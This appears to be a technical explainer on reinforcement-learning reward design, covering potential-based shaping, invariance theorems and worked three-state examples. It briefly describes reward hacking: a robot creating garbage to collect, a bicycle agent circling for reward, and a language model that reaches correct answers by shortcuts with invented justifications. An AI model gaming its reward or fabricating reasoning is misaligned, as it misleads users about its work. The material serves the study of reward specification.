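# When an agent's own reward differs from the user's utility but yields the same behavior

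## Rewards, policies and degrees of agreement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A reward function assigns these rewards. It can differ from what the user wants, sometimes without doing harm. If the agent's reward is exactly double the user's scoring of events, the agent ranks every course of action as the user does. Other differences are harmful. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage can earn more by making new garbage and collecting that too.

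The user's utility is the reward function that scores outcomes as the user values them, while the agent's reward is the one the agent itself maximizes. If the agent acquired its goal through training, its reward may also differ from the one its trainers used. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates a designer, who holds the preferences, from a learning agent, which acts and may observe less than the designer does.

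Designers often deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the user's utility. The original reward for a task may come only at the goal, so an agent that has not yet reached the goal has nothing to learn from. A teacher can then substitute a designed reward that gives more frequent signals. Devidze notes that countless reward functions lead to the same optimal behavior. It is hard to know which ones do, and what "the same behavior" must mean for the user to lose no utility.

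### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. In the notation of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the process consists of:

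- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A;
- a transition rule τ, where τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a starting distribution μ₀, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ by action a;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward.

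With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A terminal state is one the agent never leaves and where it receives a reward of 0 at every step.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

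Two further functions record what an agent can expect. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s for an agent that follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. For an agent that always chooses as well as possible, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

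The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q\*. A policy is optimal if an agent following it takes only optimal actions. At least one optimal policy always exists, and there may be many because actions can tie. The policy ordering ranks all policies by J(π), the expected return from the starting distribution.

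Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can reach the highest possible J and still prescribe terrible actions in states that the agent never visits under it. They therefore call a policy optimal only if its actions are optimal in every state. The stricter definition makes sense here because an agent may end up in an unexpected state.

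### An environment with three states

A small environment is enough to show most of what can happen. It has a starting state s0, an intermediate state s1 and a terminal state s2. From s0 the agent can go to s2 either directly or through s1. Skalse and Abate use an environment of this shape; the following numbers are illustrative. Let γ = 0.9, and let the user's utility be as follows.

| Route | Utility of each step | Return |
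|---|---|---|
| Direct: s0 → s2 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour: s0 → s1 → s2 | 0, then 1.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 |

The user prefers the detour, by a margin of 0.08. In terms of the Q-function, Q\*(s0, direct) = 1 and Q\*(s0, detour) = 1.08.

The agent has only one real choice, at s0, so the probability p of taking the detour is enough to describe any policy. The expected return is 1 + 0.08p. The only optimal policy has p = 1, and the policy ordering ranks higher p above lower p. The user's regret, meaning the utility the user loses because the agent does not follow the user's best policy, is 0.08(1 − p). If the agent tosses a fair coin at s0, the regret is 0.04.

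### How far preferences fix a utility function

Some differences between two rewards are harmless for a reason much older than reinforcement learning. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling and colleagues restate it for lotteries over histories, that is, over whole courses of events. The theorem needs four axioms:

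- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the user prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a user who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, likes A at least as well as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the user prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

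Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the user always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique only up to positive scaling and the addition of a constant, so au + b represents the same preferences for any a > 0 and any b.

The expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so when a is positive, the lottery that was ahead stays ahead. No other change to u preserves the user's preferences over lotteries. By continuity, the user is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some lottery with probability q of the best outcome and 1 − q of the worst. The utility of that outcome must then be q times the best utility plus 1 − q times the worst, so choosing numbers for the best and worst outcomes determines all the others. The user's utility is thus a family of functions, and an agent's reward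 can be any member of that family without making the agent prefer different lotteries from the user.

Adding a constant to the whole return doesn't change the best policy, but adding one to the reward at every step can. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 on each step before it reaches s2, perhaps to hurry it along. The direct route now has a return of 0.9. The detour incurs the penalty twice, so its return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.89, and the agent switches to the direct route. If the penalty also continued forever in s2, both routes would lose the same total and the detour would be better again.

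Skalse and colleagues work out what the theorem implies for rewards on single steps. Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories from the possible starting states determine the reward up to multiplication by a positive constant, changes on steps the agent can never reach, and a restricted form of potential-based shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps.

The four axioms yield a utility for whole histories, but they don't guarantee that it splits into a discounted sum of rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues show that it does exactly when a fifth axiom holds, which requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by that step's discount. Some goals people hold violate this axiom. For example, a user who dislikes variation in the total reward may want the agent's next choice to depend on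 how much it has already collected. What follows assumes that the user's utility satisfies the axiom with one fixed discount γ.

### Five degrees of agreement

Now put the user's utility and the agent's reward side by side in one environment, with the same transition rule and the same discount factor. "They lead to the same behavior" could mean at least five things. In order of increasing strength, with an example of each from the three-state environment or a small extension of it:

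1. Shared optimum: at least one policy is optimal under both. Example: the agent's reward for the direct route is 1.08 and otherwise equals the user's utility, so the agent's two routes tie.
2. Contained optima: every policy that is optimal for the agent is optimal for the user. Example: a second detour, through an extra state, is also worth 1.08 to the user, while the agent's reward slightly favors the original detour.
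3. Identical optima: the two sets of optimal policies are the same. Example: an extra road from s0 to s2 is worth 0.5 to the user and 1.05 to the agent, and both still rank the detour first.
4. Identical ordering: the two rank all policies alike. Example: the agent's reward includes a bonus of 5 for setting off on the direct route and landing in s1, which never happens in this environment.
5. Identical ordering everywhere: the two rank all policies alike under every transition rule. Example: the agent's reward is double the user's utility on every step.

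Each condition implies the ones before it, and none implies the ones after it.

A shared optimum is too weak a condition to help the user much. In the example of a shared optimum, the agent has no reason to prefer the detour, and if it goes directly the user loses 0.08. With larger numbers, the loss would be larger. If an agent's reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, so it shares an optimum with every possible user, including users who want opposite things, yet it may do anything.

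Such an agent's behavior depends on how it breaks ties. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, models this with a rule that selects one policy from the optimal set, and shows that a tiny change in reward can change which policy is selected. Adding 0.001 to the agent's reward for the direct route makes it always go directly, while subtracting 0.001 makes it always take the detour. Xu argues that ties of this kind are common in large language models. Suppose a model earns reward for a correct final answer and nothing for valid reasoning. Sound reasoning is then optimal, but so is a shortcut to the right answer followed by an invented justification. Sound reasoning is also optimal for a user who cares about the reasoning, but the reward does not favor it over the shortcut. Xu describes breaking the tie deliberately with a small extra reward for the behavior the user wants.

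If every policy that is optimal for the agent's reward is also optimal for the user's utility, the user has zero regret. However the agent breaks ties among its optimal policies, the one it chooses gives the user the highest expected utility the environment allows. The agent may have preferences where the user is indifferent, such as between two equally good detours, but these don't reduce the user's expected utility.

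The direction of the containment matters. If instead every policy that is optimal for the user is optimal for the agent, the user has no guarantee, as the all-zero reward again shows. Definitions in the literature do not always distinguish containment from equality. Devidze lists "invariance" among the desirable properties of a designed reward and first defines it as containment, where a policy optimal for the designed reward must also be optimal for the original one. In the same sentence, Devidze restates the requirement as leaving the set of optimal policies unaltered, which would make the optima identical and is more than the user needs.

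Identical optima are still worth studying because the relation is symmetric and transitive, so it sorts all rewards into equivalence classes, whose members are interchangeable for anyone who wants an optimal policy. Containment is not symmetric, since the agent's reward can be a safe substitute for the user's utility when the reverse substitution would be unsafe. Grouping rewards that order policies identically also produces equivalence classes, but finer ones. Skalse and Abate build their comparison of rewards on these two equivalence relations. In their setting, where every action is available in every state, they prove that any environment larger than one state with two actions has some pair of rewards with the same optimal policies but different orderings.

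The difference between those two relations affects the user only if the agent can err, as most agents can. Skalse and colleagues observe that practical learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. In the example with the extra road, an agent that overlooks the detour takes the route it ranks next, the extra road, and the user gets 0.5. If the agent had ranked the routes as the user does, it would have gone directly and the user would have got 1. The best route is the same under both rewards, but overlooking it lowers the user's utility by 0.58 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

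Even an identical ordering is known to hold only in the environment where someone has checked it. In the earlier example, the agent gets a bonus of 5 for setting off directly and landing in s1, a step the user values at 0. Suppose the direct route becomes slippery, so that the agent now lands in s1 one time in ten and has to go on from there. To the user, the direct action is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.08 = 1.008, still less than the detour's 1.08. To the agent, the bonus adds 0.1 × 5, which brings the value to 1.508, so the agent now goes directly even though neither reward function has changed.

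Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can rank all policies alike under every transition rule and still express different preferences. Suppose that in a certain state, one action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to another state. One reward function assigns 1 to staying and 0.5 to moving, the other assigns 0.5 to staying and 1 to moving, and both are 0 on all other steps. Under any fixed transition rule, each return is a positive number multiplied by the discounted count of how often the agent takes that action there, so both functions rank all policies by that count. A user who could choose directly between staying and moving would still care which function was right. No policy offers that choice, because the agent picks only the action, and the transition rule determines whether it stays or moves.

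## Changing the reward without changing the best policy

When the direct route became slippery, a bonus that had previously made no difference to the agent's behavior sent it the wrong way. A designer who does not know the transition rule in advance therefore needs extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged under every transition rule. A general method for constructing such rewards grew out of attempts to make agents learn faster.

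Researchers call the technique shaping, after a method of animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes how to teach a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the whole trick may never get to give a reward, so the dog is first rewarded for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. For an artificial agent, the designer adds a shaping term F(s, a, s′) to the original reward R(s, a, s′), and the agent maximizes the sum. Here R is the user's utility, and R + F is the agent's reward.

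### A bonus for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It collected the reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

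Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states with no discounting. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1. The agent gains 1 on each round trip and can repeat it forever, so its total eventually exceeds any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

The same thing happens in the three-state environment if a road leads back from s1 to s0. Suppose this road is worth 0 to the user, and the designer gives the agent an extra reward of 0.5 each time it goes from s0 to s1. The detour is now worth 0.5 + 1.08 = 1.58 to the agent. Going back and forth forever gives it 0.5 on every second step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. The agent therefore never reaches s2, and the user gets 0 instead of 1.08.

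The designer can repair this by taking the bonus back when the agent leaves s1. The deduction comes one step later than the bonus, so it has to be larger, at 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. A round trip then adds 0.5 − 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0 to the agent's return.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of bookkeeping into a theorem. The designer picks a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, its potential, and adds

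F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On every step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The repaired bonus sets Φ(s1) = 0.556 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The term "potential" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that in a conservative force field, the energy needed to move along a path depends only on where the path starts and ends.

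To see why the agent's best policy stays the same, write out the shaping terms along any course of events, each with the discount it has in the return:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps only two terms remain, so the return under the agent's reward is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

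As T grows, γᵀ shrinks toward 0, and so does the term it multiplies. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same constant.

The same holds for the return from any later state, so for every policy π the Q-function under the agent's reward is Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so all actions in a state move up or down together and the best one stays the best. Klassen reaches the same result for optimal policies through the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives

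Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*.

Neither argument depends on the transition rule, so the agent and the user rank all policies alike in every environment, which is the strongest of the five degrees of agreement. The differences in expected return between policies are also the same, so if an agent falls short of its own best expected return by 0.04, the user loses exactly 0.04. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975, which is earlier than the usual citation.

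### The worked example with a large potential

The shaping terms do not have to be small. In the original three-state environment, let Φ(s1) = −10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere.

| Step | User's utility | Shaping term | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s0 → s1 | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | −9 |
| s1 → s2 | 1.2 | −(−10) = 10 | 11.2 |

The detour now begins with a large penalty, but its return is still −9 + 0.9 × 11.2 = 1.08, and the direct route is still worth 1. An agent that maximizes the full discounted return therefore takes the detour, although one that looked only one step ahead would refuse it.

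The agreement also holds on the slippery road. If the direct action lands in s1 one time in ten, its value to the agent is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9 + 0.9 × 11.2) = 1.008, exactly its value to the user. The bonus of 5 for landing in s1 failed under the same change because no later deduction balanced it.

A well-chosen potential can make the task easier. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) equals the highest expected return available from s, the best value in every state becomes 0. In the example, this means Φ(s0) = 1.08, Φ(s1) = 1.2 and Φ(s2) = 0. Both steps of the detour then give the agent a reward of 0, and the direct step gives 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. The penalty for the mistake is now immediate and equals the user's regret. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can also serve as the potential. Ng and colleagues experimented with a grid in which each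 step gave a reward of −1 and attempted moves succeeded 80 percent of the time. Their estimate for each square was minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and they tried both the full estimate and half of it.

### What other additions can do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then adding F changes the best policy for some transition rule and reward R.

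If a user is indifferent to everything, R is 0 on every step and all policies are optimal. A harmless F must keep them all optimal, so all actions in a state s must have the same value under F alone. If we write that value as −Φ(s), the Bellman equation in an environment without chance is −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), so F must follow the shaping formula, F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The converse guarantees only that F does harm in some environment with some reward, which need not be the ones the designer has. Adding 0.05 to the direct route is not potential-based shaping, but it does no harm for the user in the example, because it raises the direct route only to 1.05 and the detour is worth 1.08. If another user valued the last step of the detour at 1.15, the detour would be worth only 1.035, and the same 0.05 would make the agent take the direct route when the detour was better for that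 user. Doubling the user's utility is also harmless and usually not potential-based. It adds a second copy of R, which can mislead the agent if the designer adds it to a different user's utility. In a single known environment, the full set of interchangeable rewards is much larger than the set that potential-based shaping produces.

The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. In a maze, for example, they know that the agent cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse still holds when the designer can rule out some transitions, on one condition: if the agent might get from a state to either of two next states, there must be two different actions, one that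 could lead to each. They leave open whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

### Where the cancellation can fail

The guarantee depends on the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishing, which requires Φ to be bounded. Φ is always bounded when there are finitely many states, but the guarantee can fail in an endless corridor with states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the user is indifferent to everything, γ = 0.9, and state n has potential 1/0.9ⁿ, which grows without limit. A step to the right then adds 0.9 × 1/0.9ⁿ⁺¹ − 1/0.9ⁿ = 0, while standing still in state 0 adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. The agent therefore prefers to walk right forever, although the user has no preference. The leftover term stays at 1 on this walk because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it.

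The γ in the shaping term must also equal the agent's discount factor, because otherwise the terms from neighboring steps don't cancel.

The condition most easily overlooked in practice concerns the end of an episode, meaning one run of the task. Many training programs stop as soon as the agent reaches an end state, so the discounted potential of that state is added to the agent's reward and never subtracted. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.5, and the potential is 1 at the second exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent now receives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for stepping to the second exit, so it chooses the exit that is worth half as much to the user. If the episode had continued in the end state, shaping would have reduced the reward by 0.1 on every later step, and after discounting, these reductions would have exactly cancelled the gain.

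*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of the same kind with larger numbers. One exit gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The agent prefers the exit with no reward for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem to the potentials of the states just before the exits. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends fixes the problem, as long as this includes episodes that end because time ran out. The state where time runs out then has potential 0 in that episode, but keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

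The same problem can arise with a single exit if the routes to it differ in length. For example, the penalty of 0.1 per step that earlier made the agent abandon the detour is what a constant potential of 1 produces when the designer forgets to set Φ(s2) to 0, since 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The leftover is 0.9 after the direct route and 0.81 after the detour, a difference of 0.09, which outweighs the user's margin of 0.08. With Φ(s2) = 0, the last step on either route carries a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1. The direct route is then worth 0 and the detour 0.08, so the agent again prefers the detour by the user's margin.

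### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem compares finished policies, so it does not rule out effects of shaping on an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that potential-based shaping affects Q-learning in the same way as a change to the initial estimates. Q-learning is a common algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after every step. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections, so their estimates for state s always differ by Φ(s). They therefore choose actions in the same way, provided their choices depend only on differences between the estimates in a state, which is true of almost all methods of choosing actions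 in reinforcement learning.

Shaping thus works like a first guess about how good each state is, and a bad guess can keep a learner from finding the best policy. For example, suppose the potential at s1 is −10, and a learner starts with all estimates at 0, replaces an estimate completely after each step, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If it tries the detour first, its estimate for that action drops to −9. It then tries the direct route, gets a reward of 1, and never takes the detour again. The detour is still optimal under the agent's reward, but this learner will not discover that. A learner that occasionally tries other actions will discover it on its second attempt at the detour, because by then it has learned about the reward of 11.2 for the step out of s1.

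Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that initial Q-value estimates can greatly affect how long a learner takes to reach a distant goal. If the estimates are below the true values, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the usefulness of shaping depends on how the potential compares with the initial Q-values and the environment's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing which policy is best. An agent that fails to find the best policy can still leave the user with less utility, so it matters which of two theoretically equivalent rewards the designer uses for training.

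### Potentials that change or depend on the action

Designers often want to revise the potential as they, or the agent, learn more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews what is known about this. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that the policy ordering survives if the shaping term is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in use at time t. The sum still cancels, because the potential the agent receives on entering a state is the one it pays back on leaving. The potentials must stay bounded over time, and those of end states must not depend on what the agent did before.

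Suppose the designer changes Φ(s1) from −10 to −5, and the first step of the detour uses the old value while the second uses the new one. The agent gets −9 on arrival and 1.2 + 5 = 6.2 afterwards, for a return of −3.42, so it switches to the direct route. Such mismatches can easily arise in programs that store old steps and train on them again. As Bahrpeyma explains, a program loses the guarantee if it keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but recomputes the potential for the state it entered. If it recomputes both with the current potential, each version of the task has the right best policy, but the learner has to adapt as the rewards keep changing. Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming the guarantee for potentials that depend on the learner's own estimates. The theorem then applies to a larger process in which those estimates are part of the state, so it does not guarantee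 that the best policy in the original environment stays the same.

Another extension lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that a designer can recommend particular actions. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. This subtracts Φ(s, a) from each Q-value. Because that amount can differ between actions in the same state, the agent has to add it back before comparing them. In the three-state environment, let Φ be 0.2 for the detour action at s0 and 0 otherwise. The agent's Q-value for the detour falls to 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.88, below the direct route's 1. An agent that compares these values without correcting them takes the direct route, although the designer recommended the detour. Adding 0.2 back returns the detour's value to 1.08, and the agent chooses it.

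### Can any bonus be made safe?

People who want to help an agent would usually rather reward whatever looks sensible, such as moving right or down in a grid whose goal is in the lower right corner, than design a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method to convert such a bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. It learns an action-dependent potential from the bonus while the agent learns the task. They argued that if this potential starts at 0, the agent doesn't need to add anything back to its learned values when it chooses an action.

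In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in that argument. The amount to add back is the current potential, which is no longer 0 once learning has begun. They tested the method on a grid of four squares with an adviser that rewarded steps away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the method did not settle on the shortest path, and more exploration didn't help. With the correct amount added back, the agents found the shortest path despite the bad advice. But given good advice, they learned more slowly than agents with no advice. The potential kept changing, so the amount they added back no longer matched the amounts that had shaped their earlier rewards.

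Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it to bias its choice of actions. The weight of this bias falls to 0 during training. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy with bad advice. However, they chose how quickly the bias faded according to the quality of the advice. The best setting was 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad, so a user who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess.

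Bonuses for exploring can also change which policy is best. A common bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps when the task itself rarely gives any reward. But it can also keep an agent watching a noisy television, because every picture is new. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods that keep the best policy unchanged by subtracting the bonuses again. One subtracts them all at the end of the episode, and the other follows each bonus with a later deduction, enlarged to make up for the delay. Both need episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on what the agent does later.

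Forbes and colleagues tried both methods, along with the fading bias of Behboudian and colleagues, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare. All three preserve the best policy, but none did better than an agent with the unmodified novelty bonus. Forbes and colleagues' own method did better than the novelty bonus alone. It changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are optimal. In the three-state environment, it would leave a bonus of 0.05 on the direct route unchanged, because the detour is still optimal, but it would cut a bonus of 0.3 to just under 0.08.

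Forbes and colleagues prove that some of the bonuses their method allows are not differences of potentials. This doesn't contradict the converse, which concerns a term fixed without knowledge of the environment. Their correction depends on the particular task, and it preserves less, since the agent may rank inferior policies differently from the user. Its ideal form also requires the true optimal values. In practice, the method uses the agent's own estimates, and Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee then assumes training settles on stable policies.

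### Shaping in language-model training

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and may receive a single score when the answer is complete. To give feedback earlier, the developer can spread that score over the tokens. Bahrpeyma's review cites a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues that does this while keeping the total the same. For example, if an answer with a score of 1 has four tokens, each might receive 0.25. Without discounting, every complete answer keeps its return, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy doesn't change. A discount factor below 1 would break this argument, because reward would count for more when given earlier.

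Another option is to have a second AI model judge the work so far. Suppose it estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer at 0.4 for the problem alone, 0.7 after one line and 0.9 after two. If these estimates are used as a potential without discounting, the first line earns 0.3 and the second earns 0.2. The final answer earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. The totals are 0.6 and −0.4, so a correct answer still earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one. An unsound argument that the judge rates highly gains nothing overall. If the developer instead rewarded every line with the estimate itself, the model could add ten more lines rated at 0.9 and earn 9 for them, far more than for a correct answer, just as the bicycle could earn reward by going in circles. The review also mentions 2026 work by Müller and Kudenko that updates a shaping potential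 using preferences from a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. A potential that keeps changing needs the pairing of old and new values described above.

Much language-model training does not add to an original reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the predicted scores. In other systems, a language model writes the reward function as program code and revises it based on training results. Bahrpeyma classes both as replacing the reward, and concludes that invariance with respect to the original task is undefined for them unless someone supplies a construction that links the new reward to the old one. A learned or freely written reward may give credit for intermediate steps as if the user wanted them for their own sake. A developer can still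 add potential-based shaping to such a reward, but that preserves the best policy for the reward as written, including its mistakes.

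## Every reward that gives the same behavior in one environment

Potential-based shaping preserves the agent's behavior under every transition rule, but a user whose agent will act in only one known environment needs it preserved only there. When the transition rule and the discount factor are fixed, many more rewards give the same behavior, and two theorems together describe all of them. One covers the rewards that rank every policy as the user does, and the other covers those that have the same optimal policies as the user's utility but may rank other policies differently. Both assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

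### Changes that keep the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies alike in a given environment exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number;
- potential-based shaping with the environment's discount factor;
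- successor redistribution, which changes the rewards across the possible next states of an action but keeps that action's expected reward the same.

Only successor redistribution depends on the transition rule. On the slippery road, going directly takes the agent to s2 with probability 0.9 and to s1 with probability 0.1. The user values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 0, so the expected utility is 0.9. If the agent instead gets 2 for arriving in s2 and −9 for slipping into s1, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as the expected utility.

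The user and the agent now disagree about whether slipping is better than arriving. For the user, slipping is slightly better, because the trip continues from s1 and is worth 1.08 in total, compared with 1 for arriving. For the agent, slipping is worth −9 + 1.08 = −7.92, compared with 2 for arriving. This disagreement never affects a choice, because no policy can change how often the agent slips once it has chosen the direct route. It would affect an agent that also disliked variation in its return, because −9 and 2 are much further apart than 0 and 1.

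Skalse and colleagues prove that successor redistribution is the only change to a reward that leaves every Q-value the same. This follows from the Bellman equation. An action's expected reward is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows, so the Q-values and the expected rewards determine each other. Spreading an action's reward differently over its possible next states changes neither, as long as the expected reward stays the same. A reward for a step that never happens has a weight of 0 in the expectation, so a designer can set it to anything. This is why the bonus of 5 for landing in s1 was harmless as long as the road was dry.

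The table below applies the three changes in turn on the slippery road, with γ = 0.9. The shaping uses Φ(s1) = 3 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The redistribution adds 1 to the reward when the agent arrives and subtracts 9 when it slips.

| | User's utility | After doubling | After shaping | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, arrives in s2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct, slips into s1 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −6.3 |
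| Detour, s0 → s1 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| s1 → s2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **Value of going directly** | 1.008 | 2.016 | 2.016 | 2.016 |
| **Value of the detour** | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

The user's utility would be hard to guess from the last column, because the step the user values most, from s1 to s2, has become a penalty. Yet both routes are worth exactly twice as much to the agent as to the user, so the agent ranks every policy as the user does. Skalse and Abate also show that the designer can make the changes in any order by adjusting the amounts. For instance, shaping before doubling would require Φ(s1) = 1.5.

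### How much of the reward matters

Consider a grid of 100 squares with four moves. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state, which makes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 numbers. For each of the 400 pairs of a square and a move, only the expected reward matters, so redistribution leaves 99 of the 100 numbers free. That accounts for 39,600 dimensions. Shaping accounts for another 100, one for each square's potential. This leaves 300 dimensions, or in general

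|S|²|A| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1).

Scaling then removes the overall size of what is left, but not the proportions. If moves in the grid always succeed, each has only one possible next state, so all 39,600 dimensions of redistribution are rewards for steps that never happen.

A policy for this grid also has 300 free numbers, because three probabilities in each square determine the fourth. The proof that no other change preserves the ordering depends on this match. A policy's expected return is the sum of each step's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that step. These counts do not depend on the reward, so the expected return is a linear function of them. If two linear functions rank all policies alike, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling can remove the multiple, and shaping can remove the constant.

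The remaining difference between the rewards adds nothing to the return of any policy. In the grid, the counts of all possible policies span 301 dimensions, so such differences span 40,000 − 301 = 39,699. Redistribution provides 39,600 of these. Shaping provides the other 99, because the potential must now average 0 over the starting states. Together they account for every such difference, so there is no fourth kind of change.

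The 300 remaining numbers are the losses from single mistakes. Each is the expected utility the user loses if the agent takes a given action once and acts optimally afterwards. On the slippery road, the loss from going directly is 1.08 − 1.008 = 0.072. At least one action in every state has a loss of 0, so at most |A| − 1 losses per state can be positive.

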